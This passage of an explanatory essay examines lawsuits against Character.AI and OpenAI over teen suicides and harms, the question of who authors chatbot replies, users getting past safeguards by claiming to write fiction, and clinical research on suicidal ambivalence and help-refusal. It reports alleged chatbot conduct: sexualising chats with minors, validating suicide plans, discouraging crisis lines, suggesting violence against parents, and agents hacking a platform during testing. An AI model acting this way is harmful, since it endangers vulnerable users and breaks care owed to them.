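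Even if Ruoti is right about the edits, the characters also turned conversations sexual without them. In August 2024, Garcia's side ran a test with another account registered to a 13-year-old. The tester wrote 80 words to one character, at first as a child might write to a parent, and did not ask for anything sexual. The character wrote 4,135 words and made the conversation sexual. The word counts alone prove little, because a short message can steer a long reply. Gizmodo's *It Talked About Kidnapping Me* described a recording of the session in which most of the characters made the conversation sexual quickly and without prompting.

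OODA Loop reported that after the first lawsuits, Character.AI developed a separate model for teenagers and stopped minors from editing replies. The company could therefore have removed editing for minors without closing the app to them.

### Who writes what in a harmless story

Suppose a user called Priya creates a character, Captain Wren, who keeps a lighthouse on a stormy island. She describes him as gruff but kind and writes some sample dialogue in which he complains about gulls. She also writes in his definition that he never leaves the island. For his greeting, she writes, "Mind the third step, it's loose." Another user, Tom, opens a chat with Wren using the persona of a shipwrecked sailor.

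Priya, not the model, wrote the whole greeting. The company displayed it and may also have recommended the character to Tom. Tom chose his own words when he typed that his boat had sunk and asked for tea, but he was responding to a scene that Priya had set.

The captain replies that the kettle is on and that Biscuit the cat has taken the good chair. The model generated that reply, including the cat, which neither Priya nor Tom had mentioned. Priya supplied the captain's manner and the lighthouse, and Tom asked for the tea. The company trained the model to continue scenes like this one and decided which replies its filter would block.

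Tom doesn't like cats, so he asks for another reply, and this time the captain offers him soup. The model wrote both replies, but Tom chose which one to keep. He then edits the reply so that the captain also gives him the keys to the lamp room. Tom wrote that sentence, though it appears under the captain's name.

In the next reply, the captain shows Tom how to light the lamp and says he will row to the mainland at dawn. The lamp lesson follows from Tom's edit, but the model added the trip, which breaks Priya's rule that the captain never leaves the island. The company could have built software to check each reply against the definition, but it would have had to decide that the rule mattered more than a lively story.

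The saved chat would show only what Tom and the captain said, with one line marked as edited. Working out who contributed what would also require Priya's definition, the discarded reply about the cat, the captain's words before Tom changed them, and the company's instructions to the model. A parent would find almost none of these on a child's phone.

### How much of the story was Sewell's?

Sewell shaped much of the story. He chose Daenerys, took a name from her world and kept up the role-play for months. In the last exchange, as the court quotes it, he was the first to write about coming home, and he asked about coming right now. An actor improvising with a stranger would normally play along with such lines, because both had agreed to keep the scene going. On this view, the chatbot continued the romance Sewell had chosen, and nothing in his last messages showed that he meant anything else.

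That argument does not work for the earlier exchange, in which Sewell spoke openly about suicide. An actor who heard that from a 14-year-old would be expected to stop the scene.

Even in the last exchange, the role did not determine the model's reply. Sewell had chosen a love story, but when he wrote that he would come home, it was the model that added "as soon as possible". A reply that told him to wait, or asked what was wrong, would have been just as faithful to the character of Daenerys.

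The company also decided when a character should drop its role. Dominic Perella, then its interim chief executive, told Axios that models made for consumer entertainment should be "fun to talk to". A character is less fun when it breaks off to give a crisis referral. In October 2024, Character.AI told Gizmodo that within the past six months it had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when they used terms related to self-harm or suicide. Had the pop-up existed before Sewell's death, it might have interrupted the exchange about a plan, but it probably would not have appeared in his last exchange, because he didn't explicitly mention self-harm or suicide there.

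His age also makes it harder to hold him responsible for the story. Common Sense Media, which tested the platform, notes that adolescents are more likely to test boundaries and act on impulse. A company should expect a curious 14-year-old to rewrite a reply to make it more explicit. The app told users that everything characters say is made up, but Garcia alleges that the notice was small and that many characters insisted they were human when users asked.

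She also alleges that Sewell did not understand that Dany wasn't real. His journal partly supports this, since he wrote as if the chatbot missed him too. But he could have been in danger even if he knew she was invented, just as people can grieve for characters they know are fictional. It would have been enough for him to believe that he could go where Dany was, and to treat a promise made in the story as one he could carry out.

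Character.AI's lawyers argued that the judge "need not wrestle with the novel questions" of who was speaking, because the public has a right to receive the words whoever produced them. Suzanne O'Shea, who campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, quotes the passage in *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*. The judge still let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025.

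### The other families

Two Texas parents, identified only as A.F. and A.R., sued over a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old in *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). They allege that the older child harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, and that it "convinced him that his family did not love him", Michigan Public (2024) reported. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes another alleged exchange, in which a chatbot suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time.

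Complaining about strict parents steers a chatbot in the broad sense, because it invites sympathy. But a chatbot can sympathize without agreeing that a child's family doesn't love him, let alone suggesting violence. If the quotations are accurate, the boy made an ordinary complaint and the model's replies went much further.

In Colorado, the family of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta sued after she died by suicide. She had sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 chatbots, and her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS News that Juliana had not started any of them. This differs from Ruoti's point about Sewell, because a user could start a sexual conversation without editing any replies, or edit a reply after the character had started the conversation. The full chat history would show which happened, but a screenshot of one reply might not.

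Some of the children survived with serious injuries. A mother who is suing the company testified to the Senate as Jane Doe in September 2025. Doe (2025) said her son had needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a residential treatment centre, where staff monitored him constantly to keep him alive.

### The settlements

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. By then, Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat. According to Nolan, the filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court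 dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it.

The settlement avoided a trial, at which Garcia's lawyers could have questioned Ruoti about the replies he said Sewell had rewritten and asked the company to produce the originals. Without that evidence, the public can't check how many replies Sewell changed, or whether he changed any in the conversations about suicide.

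## Do the later lawsuits also involve users who worked around safeguards?

In the Raine case, ChatGPT gave one of its worst answers after Adam worked around its safeguards by saying he was building a character. As a rough check, if such workarounds explained the harm in general, most of the later lawsuits should involve one. In at least three of them, the plaintiffs describe someone who told ChatGPT openly about suicide and got harmful replies anyway. In several others, it is unclear whether the person gave a false reason.

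### Seven cases compared

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the first large group of suits on 6 November 2025, seven in all, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people had died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the organisations said the plaintiffs had started with ordinary uses such as schoolwork, recipes and spiritual guidance.

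Public accounts of the four deaths vary greatly in how much detail they give. The most detailed is about Zane Shamblin, 23, whose conversation with ChatGPT the state of Oregon later cited in its own lawsuit. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Shamblin told ChatGPT plainly about his preparations, and that ChatGPT described his state of mind as clarity, told him he was ready and closed with an affectionate goodbye. Amaurie Lacey, 17, had turned to ChatGPT for help. His father alleges that ChatGPT caused his son's addiction and depression and eventually gave him practical advice about suicide.

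Much less is public about Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. The lawyers' petition to group the cases, which accompanies Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), gives their ages and legal claims but doesn't describe their conversations. It gives two ages for Enneking, 26 and 32. It also lists another plaintiff as 32, so that age may be a copying error.

The petition attributes all five deaths it lists, including Adam Raine's, to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". But the chats Raine's parents quote show despair rather than delusions. The lawyers had to persuade the court that the cases were alike, so the repeated phrase is better read as a legal label than as five diagnoses.

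Three more cases date from 2026. The mother of Alice Carrier, a web developer from Montreal, sued in June. In July, a California man with bipolar disorder sued after surviving a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged the attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) appears to describe the same suit. In October, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his death.

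Google also faces a similar suit over its Gemini chatbot, according to Hamit (2026) in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*. Hamit doesn't describe the conversations in that case, so we can't tell from the article whether the user worked around safeguards.

| Person | Age | How suicide came up | Workaround alleged or admitted? | What ChatGPT allegedly did | OpenAI's answer | Status |
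|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathias Habib | 15 | During talk about philosophy; he later asked directly | None mentioned | Romanticised death; helped him schedule posts to appear after he died | ChatGPT is a service, not a product | Filed October 2026; coordinated |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Unclear; he had come to ChatGPT for help | Unclear | Gave practical advice about suicide | Same | Filed November 2025; coordinated |
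| Zane Shamblin | 23 | He described his preparations openly | None mentioned | Told him he was ready and said goodbye | Same | Filed November 2025; coordinated |
| Alice Carrier | 24 | She discussed suicidal thoughts after a year of technical questions | None mentioned | Referred her to emergency services at first; later discouraged crisis lines | She used an older version, since withdrawn | Filed June 2026 |
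| Joshua Enneking | 26 (32 in one passage) | Unclear | Unclear | Caused delusions and suicidal thoughts | ChatGPT is a service, not a product | Filed November 2025; coordinated |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Unclear | Unclear | Caused delusions and suicidal thoughts | Same | Filed November 2025; coordinated |
| Man with bipolar disorder | Unclear | He shared delusions with ChatGPT | Unclear | Deepened the delusions and encouraged an attempt | Unclear | Filed July 2026 |

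If the allegations about Shamblin, Carrier and Habib are accurate, ChatGPT could give harmful replies to people who had not disguised anything. That is consistent with Adam Raine's last conversation, in which he made no claim about a fictional character. The four unclear cases may or may not have involved a workaround, because a short summary of a lawsuit might leave out a single false reason for asking given in a long conversation.

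OpenAI could also raise the misuse defence against users who didn't work around its safeguards. Its terms forbid any use of ChatGPT for self-harm, so the company could argue that everyone in the table broke them. The petitioners expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. But without a workaround, the company would be blaming a suicidal person for talking about suicide, and it couldn't claim that its safeguards would have worked if the user had been honest.

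### Alice Carrier and Mathias Habib

The cases of Alice Carrier and Mathias Habib differ greatly in how much the user did to bring up suicide. Carrier began using ChatGPT for technical problems in 2023. The next year, she started discussing suicidal thoughts and methods with it, and she died in 2025. OpenAI could argue, as it does about Adam Raine, that she kept returning to the subject herself.

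Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT at first directed her daughter to emergency services. After updates made it sound more human, it allegedly became a "confidant, a best friend, and a therapist". It then allegedly validated the daughter's suicidal thoughts, criticised her partner, discouraged her from using crisis lines and urged her to keep chatting. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that Carrier blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

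If this account is right, Carrier raised the same subject with different versions of ChatGPT and got much safer replies from the earlier one. Her requests alone would not explain the difference. But her later messages may also have been more desperate, her conversations may have been longer, or ChatGPT may have stored more about her. Sending the same messages to both versions would separate these explanations, but OpenAI has withdrawn the version she used.

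Hamit reported that OpenAI publicly responded to the suit by calling the situation heartbreaking. The company said the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since strengthened the chatbot's responses. OpenAI didn't blame Carrier in that reply. The reply also suggests that the version of the model matters, which is close to what her mother alleges.

Mathias Habib had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026, he decided to read *Meditations*, by the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. He first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he didn't want to get involved in something harmful.

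His parents allege that over the next three months ChatGPT led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says ChatGPT did so "unprompted" and convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT said ancient figures such as Seneca died in "classic Stoic fashion", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

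Without the transcripts, it is hard to assess whether the talk of death was "unprompted." A teenager who asks about Stoicism invites talk about death, because the Stoics wrote a great deal about it and any history of the school includes Seneca's death. Mathias's father observed that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, but this proves little, since both words refer to living well. The ideas did reach Mathias in a darker form, though. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that he wrote on the back of one of his paintings that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man.

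However one reads the philosophical discussion, Mathias later asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, at about two in the morning on 30 March. His parents object that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, but their objection doesn't establish what it replied or whether it gave a crisis referral. He died on 22 April. That day, according to the lawsuit, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. By that account, he stated the purpose of his request and did not use a false reason to avoid a refusal.

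The family says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems, and that police investigators named prolonged philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. If this is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue, as it did about Adam Raine, that the risk long predated ChatGPT. But most of what is public about the police findings comes from the family and its lawyers, and a teenager can hide distress from everyone around him.

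OpenAI's answer about an older version may also be less useful in Mathias's case. The first eight cases in California all concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. Mathias's conversations about philosophy began in January 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and published its work with clinicians on GPT-5. If he was using an updated model, the improvements were not enough. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, which suggests that they knew he used it. That would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on a lack of parental consent.

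### What the lawyers' choice of cases hides

The table shows what can happen, but not how often. Lawyers choose which families to represent and what to quote, and they have an incentive to prefer users who never gave the chatbot a false reason. If 80 of 100 harmful conversations involved a workaround, a firm looking for ten strong cases could take them all from the other 20, and its complaints would then contain no workarounds.

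Complaints can also omit parts of a conversation. The Raines' complaint omitted the wording of ChatGPT's refusal, and a different lawyer might have omitted Adam's statement about a character too. "None mentioned" in the table is therefore weaker evidence that a user tried no workaround than a full transcript without one would be.

Other conversations never reach a lawyer because the person's relatives can't open the account or don't know it exists. There would also be no wrongful death suit if someone in danger confided in ChatGPT and then called a friend on its advice. We therefore can't use lawsuits to estimate what share of people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT come to harm, or what share of those used a workaround.

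Even so, a few accurately reported cases can refute the claim that ChatGPT gives harmful replies only to people who deceive it. Shamblin's alleged exchange would be enough by itself if the transcript confirms it. A weaker claim, that most such replies follow a workaround, could still be true. Only OpenAI could test that, using a random sample of its own conversations.

### The coordinated proceeding in California

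The petition asked the California courts to group the Raines' suit with the seven from November 2025. Five of the eight cases concerned deaths, and the plaintiffs in the other three had survived. One of those three, Allan Brooks, alleges delusions but not suicidal thoughts. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. His order covered 12 cases, because others had been added since the petition, and recommended that they be heard in San Francisco. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the evidence and legal motions that the cases share, but each family keeps its own suit and the cases need not go to a single trial. The order also paused all the cases, including the Raines' suit, which was the first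 filed, until a coordination judge took over.

At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. In early August, the judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members did not cooperate (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

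By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, by The San Francisco Focal's count. These include cases involving people who survived and people who allege only delusions, so the total isn't a count of suicides. Its growth also depends on how fast lawyers file, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was becoming more dangerous.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects how strict a standard OpenAI must meet. Murphy's and Schulman's orders were procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death. Neither did an April 2026 federal ruling in a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after long use of ChatGPT. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue alongside a related one in state court because the two were not similar enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked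 Deaths* (2026).

Evidence showing whether these users worked around safeguards may emerge before any trial. In the petition, lawyers for the November 2025 plaintiffs estimated that they would question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts under oath and collect terabytes of records. A settlement like Character.AI's could keep most of that material private.

### The suits by the states

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, accusing the company of harming minors by providing information related to self-harm, among other things. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits with the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving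 parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. The suits also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states use workarounds as evidence against OpenAI, pointing out in their complaints that users can easily get past some of the safeguards. OpenAI can cite a workaround to shift blame onto the user when a family sues. But in a state's lawsuit over what the company promised parents, an easy workaround helps show that the promise was false, no matter who used it.

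Oregon then sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, with claims including negligence and public nuisance as well as deceptive trade practices. The state based the sum on the number of Oregon children who use ChatGPT or have access to it, Freedom Bunker reported, so the figure doesn't measure harm to any particular child. California also sued OpenAI that month, but over AI agents that broke into another company's systems during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

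Oregon also cites Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Across more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other source of help 25% of the time. That product came out after all the deaths in the table, so the result can't explain what happened to Shamblin or Habib.

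## What is a person in a suicidal crisis asking for?

When OpenAI blames a death on misuse, it relies on what the user asked for. But a request isn't good evidence of what someone in a suicidal crisis wants, because most people in a crisis want more than one thing. Clinicians describe them as ambivalent, meaning that they want to live and to die at the same time, in proportions that shift. Someone in this state can sincerely ask for help with dying while sincerely hoping that somebody will refuse.

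### Wanting to die and wanting rescue

Erwin Stengel, a psychiatrist who studied suicide attempts in Britain in the 1950s, argued that an attempt also acts as an appeal to other people, whether or not the person intends it as one. He thought a person can really be trying to die and also be trying to reach someone in the same act. Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist who helped found the study of suicide, similarly described people who want to die and also hope for rescue. He wrote that ambivalence "occurs in almost every case of suicide", in a passage quoted by Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*.

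The idea that suicidal people argue with themselves about living or dying was long based mostly on clinical observation. Harris, McLean and colleagues (2010) tested it in *The Internal Suicide Debate Hypothesis* by asking people directly, in an online survey with 1,016 responses. Of the suicidal respondents, 94% said they had argued with themselves in this way at some point, according to Teismann and colleagues. Harris and colleagues found that most of the respondents at risk also said they went online as part of this debate. Because the survey ran online, it probably overstates how many suicidal people use the internet in this way. Still, it suggests that some people were using computers to argue the question out more than a decade before today's chatbots.

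Estimates vary on how many people feel torn during a suicide attempt. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4% of whom had felt ambivalent about dying. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* gives a range of 41% to 50% for ambivalence at the time of the attempt. Timing may explain part of the difference, because someone can feel torn for weeks and then stop weighing the question in the last few minutes. Teismann and colleagues note that some people seem to push their doubts aside at that point without resolving them.

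The closest parallel to a chatbot conversation comes from young people who texted a helpline. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* quotes one who wrote, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die". Someone who read only the first sentence would badly misunderstand the writer. Others wrote that they wanted the pain to stop or their problems to be solved, and that they couldn't see another way to make that happen. Because these young people chose to contact a helpline, they were probably more open to help than most people in a suicidal crisis.

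### Measuring the two wishes

A person's wish to live and wish to die can be measured separately, without assuming that more of one means less of the other. Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck did this in 1977 with patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt. Patients whose wish to die was greater than their wish to live had shown more serious intent in their attempts.

Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*, turned this comparison into a score. A clinician rates each wish as absent (0), weak (1), or moderate to strong (2). Subtracting the rating for the wish to live from the rating for the wish to die gives a score from –2 to 2, and a higher score means a stronger leaning towards death.

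| | No wish to live | Weak wish to live | Moderate to strong wish to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No wish to die** | 0 | –1 | –2 |
| **Weak wish to die** | 1 | 0 | –1 |
| **Moderate to strong wish to die** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting one rating from the other hides how strong each wish is. In the table, a patient who feels both wishes strongly scores zero, the same as one who feels neither, although the first may be in agony and the second numb. A clinician who wants to know what someone is going through needs both ratings as well as the difference.

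Brown and colleagues applied the score to 5,814 psychiatric outpatients in Philadelphia and then checked death records. The median follow-up was 10 years, and 44 patients died by suicide. Patients with the highest possible score died by suicide at 6.51 times the rate of everyone else. The score still helped predict suicide after the researchers accounted for age, unemployment, past attempts, psychiatric hospital stays and diagnoses of depression or bipolar disorder.

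A ratio of 6.51 is less useful for judging an individual than it sounds. If about 0.7% of the other patients died by suicide over the follow-up period, a little under 5% of the highest scorers would have, so about 95 in 100 would not. The estimate is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.89 to 14.64), and the researchers tried several cut-offs before reporting this one. Clinicians had rated the patients only once, on average about four years before the suicides. They could therefore use the score to identify a group at higher risk, but not to tell who is in immediate danger.

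Later work suggests that the wish to live may matter more than the wish to die. *The ebb and flow of the wish to live* (Bryan, Rudd and colleagues, 2016) followed 152 American soldiers for two years after a recent suicide attempt or active suicidal thoughts. The soldiers were randomly assigned to brief cognitive behavioural therapy or usual care. In both groups, those who went on to attempt suicide had a weaker wish to live than those who didn't. They also had a stronger wish to die, but only in the usual-care group. The sample was small and mostly male, but the result is a reason to listen for what keeps a person alive as well as for how much they say they want to die.

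### How quickly the balance shifts

Until researchers could send questions to people's phones, they mostly asked about suicidal thoughts over the past month or year, which averages out any change within a day. *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. Participants' phones prompted them four times a day for 28 days, at random times four to eight hours apart. They rated their desire to kill themselves, their intention to do it and their ability to resist the urge, each from 0 to 4. The researchers repeated the procedure with 36 psychiatric inpatients, whose hospital stays averaged about 10 days.

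In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores spread. Every inpatient and 94.1% of the other group had at least one change that large. Loneliness, hopelessness and the feeling of being a burden rose and fell with suicidal thoughts. But how lonely someone felt at noon was of limited help in predicting how their suicidal thoughts would change by evening.

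Kleiman and colleagues recruited their first group from Reddit forums on topics related to self-harm. The participants were 23 years old on average, and about 80% were women. They skipped many of the prompts, and if they tended to do so when they felt worst, the study missed some of the most important hours. The field as a whole has still studied fairly few people. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, found 45 articles that used this method, but they came from only 23 studies.

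In a study cited by Teismann and colleagues, which took ten ratings a day for a week, changes within each person accounted for 36% of the variation in active suicidal thoughts, and lasting differences between people accounted for the rest. A user who has been suicidal for months can therefore have much better and much worse hours, and a single message is weak evidence of how they will feel in the next hour.

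### From decision to attempt

People who survive a suicide attempt often say that the suicidal episode began very shortly before it. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients within three days of an attempt. Nearly half said that 10 minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median duration of 30 minutes in India, with the middle half of answers ranging from 5 minutes to 2 hours.

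In a 2001 study, Thomas Simon and colleagues asked people who had nearly died in a suicide attempt how long they had waited between deciding and acting. About a quarter said less than five minutes, and another 47% said five minutes to an hour, according to Means Matter's *When?*. Simon's study measured from the decision, while Deisenhammer's measured from the first thought, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both also rely on the memory of people who had just been through a crisis and may have found it easier to tell a doctor that it was sudden.

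Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, partly avoided this problem by enrolling 2,744 patients at American military clinics in advance. Over the next year, 52 attempted suicide or came very close. Of those, 30 said that their suicidal thoughts or plans in that period began on the same day as the attempt or near-attempt, or after it. But the researchers lost touch with about a third of the patients, and asked the rest to recall dates up to six months later.

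Of those 30 patients, 21 had reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour earlier in their lives, so a short last episode can follow a long history. Some researchers think people can put a plan aside for years and return to it quickly in a new crisis. Adam Raine, whose suicidal thoughts went back years, partly fits this pattern. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* argues that people who die by suicide typically think about it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts involve less intent to die. Deisenhammer's patients with a longer process had also shown higher intent. Interviews with survivors may therefore make suicide seem more sudden than it is.

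In a 1978 study, the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom police or others had stopped during a suicide attempt at one public place between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, and roughly 5% had died by suicide. Seiden concluded that most people who are stopped do not go on to die by suicide some other way.

His figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that the danger ends when the crisis passes. A 5% suicide rate is far above that of the general population. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* describes a different group of patients, in which suicides were still occurring almost four decades after the original attempt, and cites an estimate that 10% to 15% of people who attempt suicide eventually die by it. The people Seiden traced may also have been more ambivalent than people nobody stopped, since hesitating gives others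 more time to step in. He had no way to compare them with similar people who were left alone.

### Refusing help

Telling a suicidal person to call a crisis line assumes they will want to. Psychologists use the term "help negation" for the tendency to refuse help as suicidal thinking gets worse, so the people who most need a crisis referral can be the least likely to follow it.

People who have been suicidal give several reasons why they found it hard to ask for help or accept it. In *Person-centred suicide prevention*, participants said that being suicidal for a while wore down their ability to accept help. One could not answer when asked about going into hospital. This participant later recognised that admission had been necessary, but at the time had felt no right to ask for anything. Others feared that people would dismiss them as attention-seeking if they asked early, or force treatment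 on them if they waited.

Other reasons for not seeking help have little to do with the state of mind that suicidal thinking produces. The participants in *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* mostly knew what help existed, but mentioned its cost and relatives who had judged or laughed at them. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* found that people who would tell nobody if they were depressed were also less likely to want help with suicidal thoughts. Some people refuse help even after treatment has started. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* reports that at least 11% of patients in earlier research had turned down follow-up care.

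Some people who have been suicidal say, once they are well, that a person in crisis should be able to refuse professional help. For *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, researchers asked three panels what a member of the public should do for someone suicidal. All of the carers and 72% of the professionals agreed that the helper must call a doctor or another professional, but only 13% of the panel members who had been suicidal themselves agreed. In that last group, 88% supported accepting the person's feelings. Someone who tells a chatbot not to mention a hotline may be showing a symptom, reporting a bad experience or stating a considered preference, and could use the same words in all three cases.

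People can also refuse help after trying and failing to get it. *Factors related to suicide's unpredictability* describes nine people who were unsure before their suicide attempts whether they wanted anyone to step in. Some showed warning signs to particular people to see how they would react. Many later hid the signs because earlier reactions had disappointed them. Adam Raine's alleged wish to leave evidence for his family to find resembles this way of testing reactions, although he told ChatGPT, not his family, about the wish.

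### One message, several meanings

Suppose a student called Nadia has been talking with her friend Ruth about an essay. Late one night, Nadia texts Ruth to ask how long it would take anyone to notice if she weren't around.

Ruth could read this as a request for information. She might work out that Nadia's flatmate is away and that their next class is on Monday, and send back an estimate. The answer would be accurate but possibly dangerous, because if Nadia is thinking about suicide, she would now know how long she could expect to be alone.

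Ruth could also read the question as a test of whether anyone cares. She would then probably answer that she'd notice by breakfast, and ask what had happened. If she gave the factual estimate instead, it would come across as proof that nobody would look for Nadia before Monday.

Or Nadia could mean both. She might want to know how long she would have and also want the question to alarm Ruth. She may not know which she wants more, and Ruth's reply could affect that. Ruth can answer without knowing what Nadia meant, because the same reply suits every reading. She can say that she would notice and ask directly whether Nadia is thinking of killing herself, without giving an estimate. If Nadia was only being gloomy about her social life, the question will just have caused an awkward minute.

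Nadia might then write that it was a joke and ask about the essay again. Ruth shouldn't take this as proof that she misread the message. It may have been a joke, but Nadia may also have said so because she felt relieved or because the reply disappointed her. Unlike a chatbot, Ruth can phone, listen to Nadia's voice and go round to the flat.

### What clinicians do

*Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances* recommends that clinicians ask patients to rate their wish to die from 1 to 10 and give their reasons for dying, then do the same for their wish to live. Repeating these questions over time shows whether either wish is changing, which a single question about suicidal thoughts would not.

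People often worry that asking someone about suicide will make things worse. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had answered repeated questions about suicide on their phones (*Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, 2026). Some said the prompts occasionally set off or intensified suicidal thoughts. The researchers found no evidence that the prompts led anyone to act on such thoughts, but 16 interviews are too few to rule out a rare harm.

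Once the person has answered, the clinician tries to validate the feeling behind the answer. The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation central to dialectical behaviour therapy, which she developed for people who were repeatedly suicidal. For her, validating means showing someone that their response makes sense given their history or present situation. The therapist looks for the part that makes sense and doesn't approve the rest.

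A man who has lost his job and is sleeping three hours a night might say that he can't bear it and that his children would be better off without him. A therapist can tell him that anyone would be worn out by what he is going through, and that it is understandable to want it to end. She shouldn't agree that his children would be better off, but she also shouldn't rush to correct him, because he may conclude that she hasn't understood how bad things are. By the same standard, ChatGPT's alleged remark that the timing of Adam Raine's death made "complete sense" approved a plan rather than validating his distress.

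Participants in *Factors related to suicide's unpredictability* often said that feeling dismissed had made their urge to die stronger. A chatbot reply that gives only a hotline number may have that effect on some people, even though it contains nothing harmful.

Teismann and colleagues advise clinicians to explore both sides of the person's ambivalence. They suggest acknowledging the reasons for dying and then making the reasons for living vivid enough to feel. The reasons for living have to be the person's own, which might include wanting to be there for a daughter or being afraid of pain. Being told that life is beautiful is unlikely to help someone who doesn't find it so. *Protective Factors Against Suicidal Acts in Major Depression* observes that researchers seldom ask why depressed patients want to live. Clinicians can use a person's reasons for living and for dying to decide what to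 work on. For example, someone who feels like a burden may need different help from someone who feels trapped.

Clinicians used to ask patients to promise that they wouldn't kill themselves. According to *Safety Planning*, there is no evidence that these promises work, and they may lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. Most services now use a safety plan, a short written list that patient and clinician make together. The best-known version, designed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, starts with the signs that a crisis is coming and what the patient can do alone to get through it. It then lists people, professionals and emergency services to contact, and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer. A crisis referral covers only one or two of these items. Patients write the plan before the next crisis, so they don't have to think of reasons to accept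 help when they are least able to.

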